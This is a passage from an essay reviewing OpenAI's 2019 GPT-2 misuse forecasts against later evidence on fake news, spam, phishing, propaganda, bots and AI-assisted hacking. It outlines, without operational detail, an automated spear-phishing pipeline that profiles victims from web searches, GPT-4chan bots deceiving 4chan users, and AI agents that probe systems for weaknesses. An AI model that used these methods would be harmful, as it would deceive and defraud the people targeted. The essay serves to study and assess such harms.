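OpenAI gave Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and her co-author Miles McCain early access to the model so they could test how readers reacted. Solaiman and colleagues describe a first survey that used hand-picked fake news stories. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, about the same as real New York Times articles.

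A second survey gave each version a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. By this measure, OpenAI had taken the bigger risk in August, when it released the 774-million version. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage tested persuasion as well as credibility. (Brundage worked at OpenAI, which the paper discloses.) To test credibility, they gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and let it write the rest. Readers found the smallest version's articles much less credible than the original, but the larger versions' articles about as credible, and in one case more so.

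To test persuasion, Kreps and colleagues used stories by the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Each participant read an original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version labeled as synthetic, and then answered questions about immigration. People found the story that suited their politics most credible, even without being told which outlet it came from. But no story, including the human-written originals, changed their views on immigration, so the result mostly shows how little a single news article can change people's views and doesn't show that GPT-2 was bad at propaganda.

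OpenAI also built a detector by fine-tuning another language model to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. It identified about 95% of the full model's text, but most of the comments it flagged could still be human if GPT-2's were rare. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and a website receives 10,000 comments, of which GPT-2 wrote 100. The detector would flag 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 human comments, so about five in six flagged comments would come from people. OpenAI considered the detector too inaccurate to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as information about the commenter's account. It also found that larger models' text was harder to detect.

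Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors did poorly on this propaganda, though the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The researchers showed what extremists could do with GPT-2, but found no extremists doing it.

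OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring online forums where people discussed it. Solaiman and colleagues report some talk of abusing the model after the February announcement, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning. This talk had declined by May. The researchers found no working tools or attacks. Government agencies are unlikely to discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

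### Spam and phishing

Spammers did eventually adopt language models. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The researchers examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of spam and about 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

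Nobody can be certain whether a machine wrote a particular email, so the researchers tested their detectors on emails sent before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. People wrote practically all of those emails, so a detector that flagged one as machine-written was almost certainly wrong, and the researchers could measure how often this happened. They used their most precise detector for the estimate, which is why it is a minimum.

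The 51% is a share, however, so it doesn't show whether the total amount of spam rose or fell. The sample also leaves out any email that got past Barracuda. The study is good evidence that criminals use the models, but it doesn't show how many people the emails fooled.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) gives some idea of what spammers gain. The machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes. Attackers also seemed to be testing different wordings of the same message to see which got past filters and attracted clicks. This is close to what OpenAI feared in 2019, but according to Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025), Asaf Cidon of Columbia, one of the study's leaders, did not think machine-written spam was a worry as long as it remained text. Filters can also judge an email by its sender and links.

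Targeted phishing looks more serious. Two experiments sent people harmless imitation phishing emails and counted who clicked on the link:

| Type of email | 2024 experiment, 101 people | 2026 experiment, about 7,700 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam or generic phishing | 12% | 3.9% |
| AI-written, tailored to the recipient | 54% | 10.0% |
| Crafted by a human expert (2024) or tailored by hand (2026) | 54% | 24.2% |

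The first, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), used volunteers who had signed up for a study. The second, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), was part of a university's security training, which is much closer to an ordinary working day. Its program searched the web for each person's email address, read the first five results, wrote a short profile of the person, and used it to write a personalized email.

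The larger experiment also separates the effect of fluent prose from the effect of personal details, which the smaller one mixed together. Generic emails did equally badly whether a person or a model wrote them, so fluent prose alone didn't help the attacker. Personal details did help, and people are still better at using them. As in the 2016 Twitter experiment, the program's advantage is its low cost. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email at about three cents. Tailoring a hundred emails therefore costs about $3 and brings in about six more clicks than sending generic ones, or roughly 50 cents per extra click.

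The senders used only open-weight models on their own computers, so no AI company could have noticed or stopped the campaign. A click is a real action, so this is better evidence of an effect than most. But a click is still several steps short of a stolen password or an empty bank account, and the senders were researchers.

### Fake news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counts what it calls AI content farms, websites that publish large amounts of machine-written and often inaccurate news. The count began at 49 in May 2023. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put it at 3,006 on 17 March 2026.

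According to The Decoder, the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Those figures don't fit a steady pace, since doubling from about 1,500 to 3,000 in a year means an average of only 125 new sites a month. Publishers had probably sped up recently, and NewsGuard had probably also become better at finding their sites, as it had just introduced an automated system with Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI detectors.

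The true number is certainly higher. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports one investigator's count of more than 15,000 in French alone. The two counts may use different definitions, and neither measures how many people visit the sites. Many of the sites exist to earn advertising money, as the Veles sites did in 2016, and some of that money comes from well-known brands that don't know where their ads appear.

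Some generated news does reach a very large audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels about Russia's war in Ukraine that used synthetic presenters, invented headlines and scripts written by language models. On 2 January 2026 one of them, Expert News, posted a video claiming that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Nearly two billion views is strong evidence that the network reached many people, even though one person can account for many views and some viewers leave after a few seconds. The view count doesn't show how many people believed the port had been destroyed.

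DCWeekly, a Russian propaganda site, posed as an American news outlet both before and after its operators began using a language model, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the two periods. PsyPost reports that the site's range of topics nearly doubled after the change, making it look more like a real newspaper. The researchers then had 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from one period or the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site.

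So the operators could publish more without losing credibility, which is what a propagandist would want from the technology. But the comparison was between two kinds of propaganda, and we can't tell from it how much either kind changed anyone's views.

### Propaganda and fake users

Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's propaganda with real propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an experiment with 8,221 Americans. They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. When a person improved the prompt or discarded the weakest articles, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals.

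This is a much larger effect than Kreps and colleagues found with GPT-2, but the two studies asked different questions. Goldstein's readers judged a specific claim they had just read about, often on an unfamiliar subject, while Kreps asked about immigration, on which most Americans already had an opinion. Both experiments also gave people the article to read, whereas a real campaign has difficulty getting its articles in front of readers.

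Outside a survey setting, real users argued with bots that Yannic Kilcher ran on 4chan. He had made their model, GPT-4chan, by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from the site's notoriously offensive politics board. The board shows a flag for each poster's apparent country, and users noticed that his first bot seemed to be posting from the Seychelles at all hours. Some thought a team of people was behind it.

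Kilcher had clearly used generated text and reached people with it. He didn't measure their opinions, but he reported one change in behaviour. Users kept accusing each other of being bots after he switched the bots off. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, soon blocked further downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

Professional influence operations have often had less success at getting replies. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five of them, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. They had used its models to write comments and articles, translate them, and correct their grammar. One Russian group posted a comment in which the model declined to play the character the group had asked for. OpenAI rated each operation's impact on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. A score of 2 meant that an operation had posted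 on several platforms but real people had not picked up its material.

These reports are the best public record of what real propagandists do with a commercial model. But they come from OpenAI, which has an interest in saying its product did little damage. They also cover only people who used its servers, so an operation using an open-weight model would not appear in them. The low scores fit the example of the 10,000 comments, where generating text easily solved only part of the campaign's problem.

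Later models may change minds more effectively by talking to people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. A conversation shifted opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a short written message from the same model. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. GPT-2 could not have held these conversations. But the participants were paid, and it is not obvious how a propagandist would get strangers to argue politics with a chatbot.

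### Harms the 2019 list missed or underrated

OpenAI's February 2019 list covered malicious uses of text but left out people who mean no harm and believe what a model writes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had not set out to deceive the court, and no restriction aimed at propagandists would have stopped them.

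The list also left out the possibility that language models might read fake news and pass it on. In October 2026 the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives. About half of the answers cited a network of websites that looked like local newspapers and promoted Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

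Nobody has shown that a model wrote the articles, and a person could easily write 16 articles. Publishers used to have trouble finding readers, but here ChatGPT put the site in front of anyone who asked about the race. NPR's test shows that the material appeared in ChatGPT's answers. Nobody knows how many voters saw such answers or voted differently because of them.

OpenAI foresaw that people would have to become more sceptical, but the consequences are more mixed than either side of the 2019 argument expected. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain worried that propagandists might produce so much noise that citizens would stop listening. Eric Zelikman similarly feared that people might distrust all writing.

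*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* tested something close to this with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. A randomly chosen group learned how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news fell slightly, including in that newspaper, yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% in the following days. Five months later they were also a little more likely to have kept their subscriptions. Doubt about what they saw elsewhere made a familiar source more valuable to these readers. But the experiment covered only images and one newspaper's existing readers, so it provides little evidence about people who trust no newspaper.

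The largest omission was hacking. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers connect an AI model to software originally meant for testing a company's defences. The model then searches for weaknesses, tries to exploit them, and learns from its failures. Criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using one such tool, Artex, which was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission.

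The agency said the weaknesses were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For now, the tools are noisy enough to detect easily. But they are cheap to run, can run continuously, and often use open-weight models or models from illegal resellers. Brundage's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had discussed automated hacking at length. OpenAI had good reason to leave it out of the GPT-2 announcement, since GPT-2 could barely keep a story about unicorns coherent and could not break into a computer.
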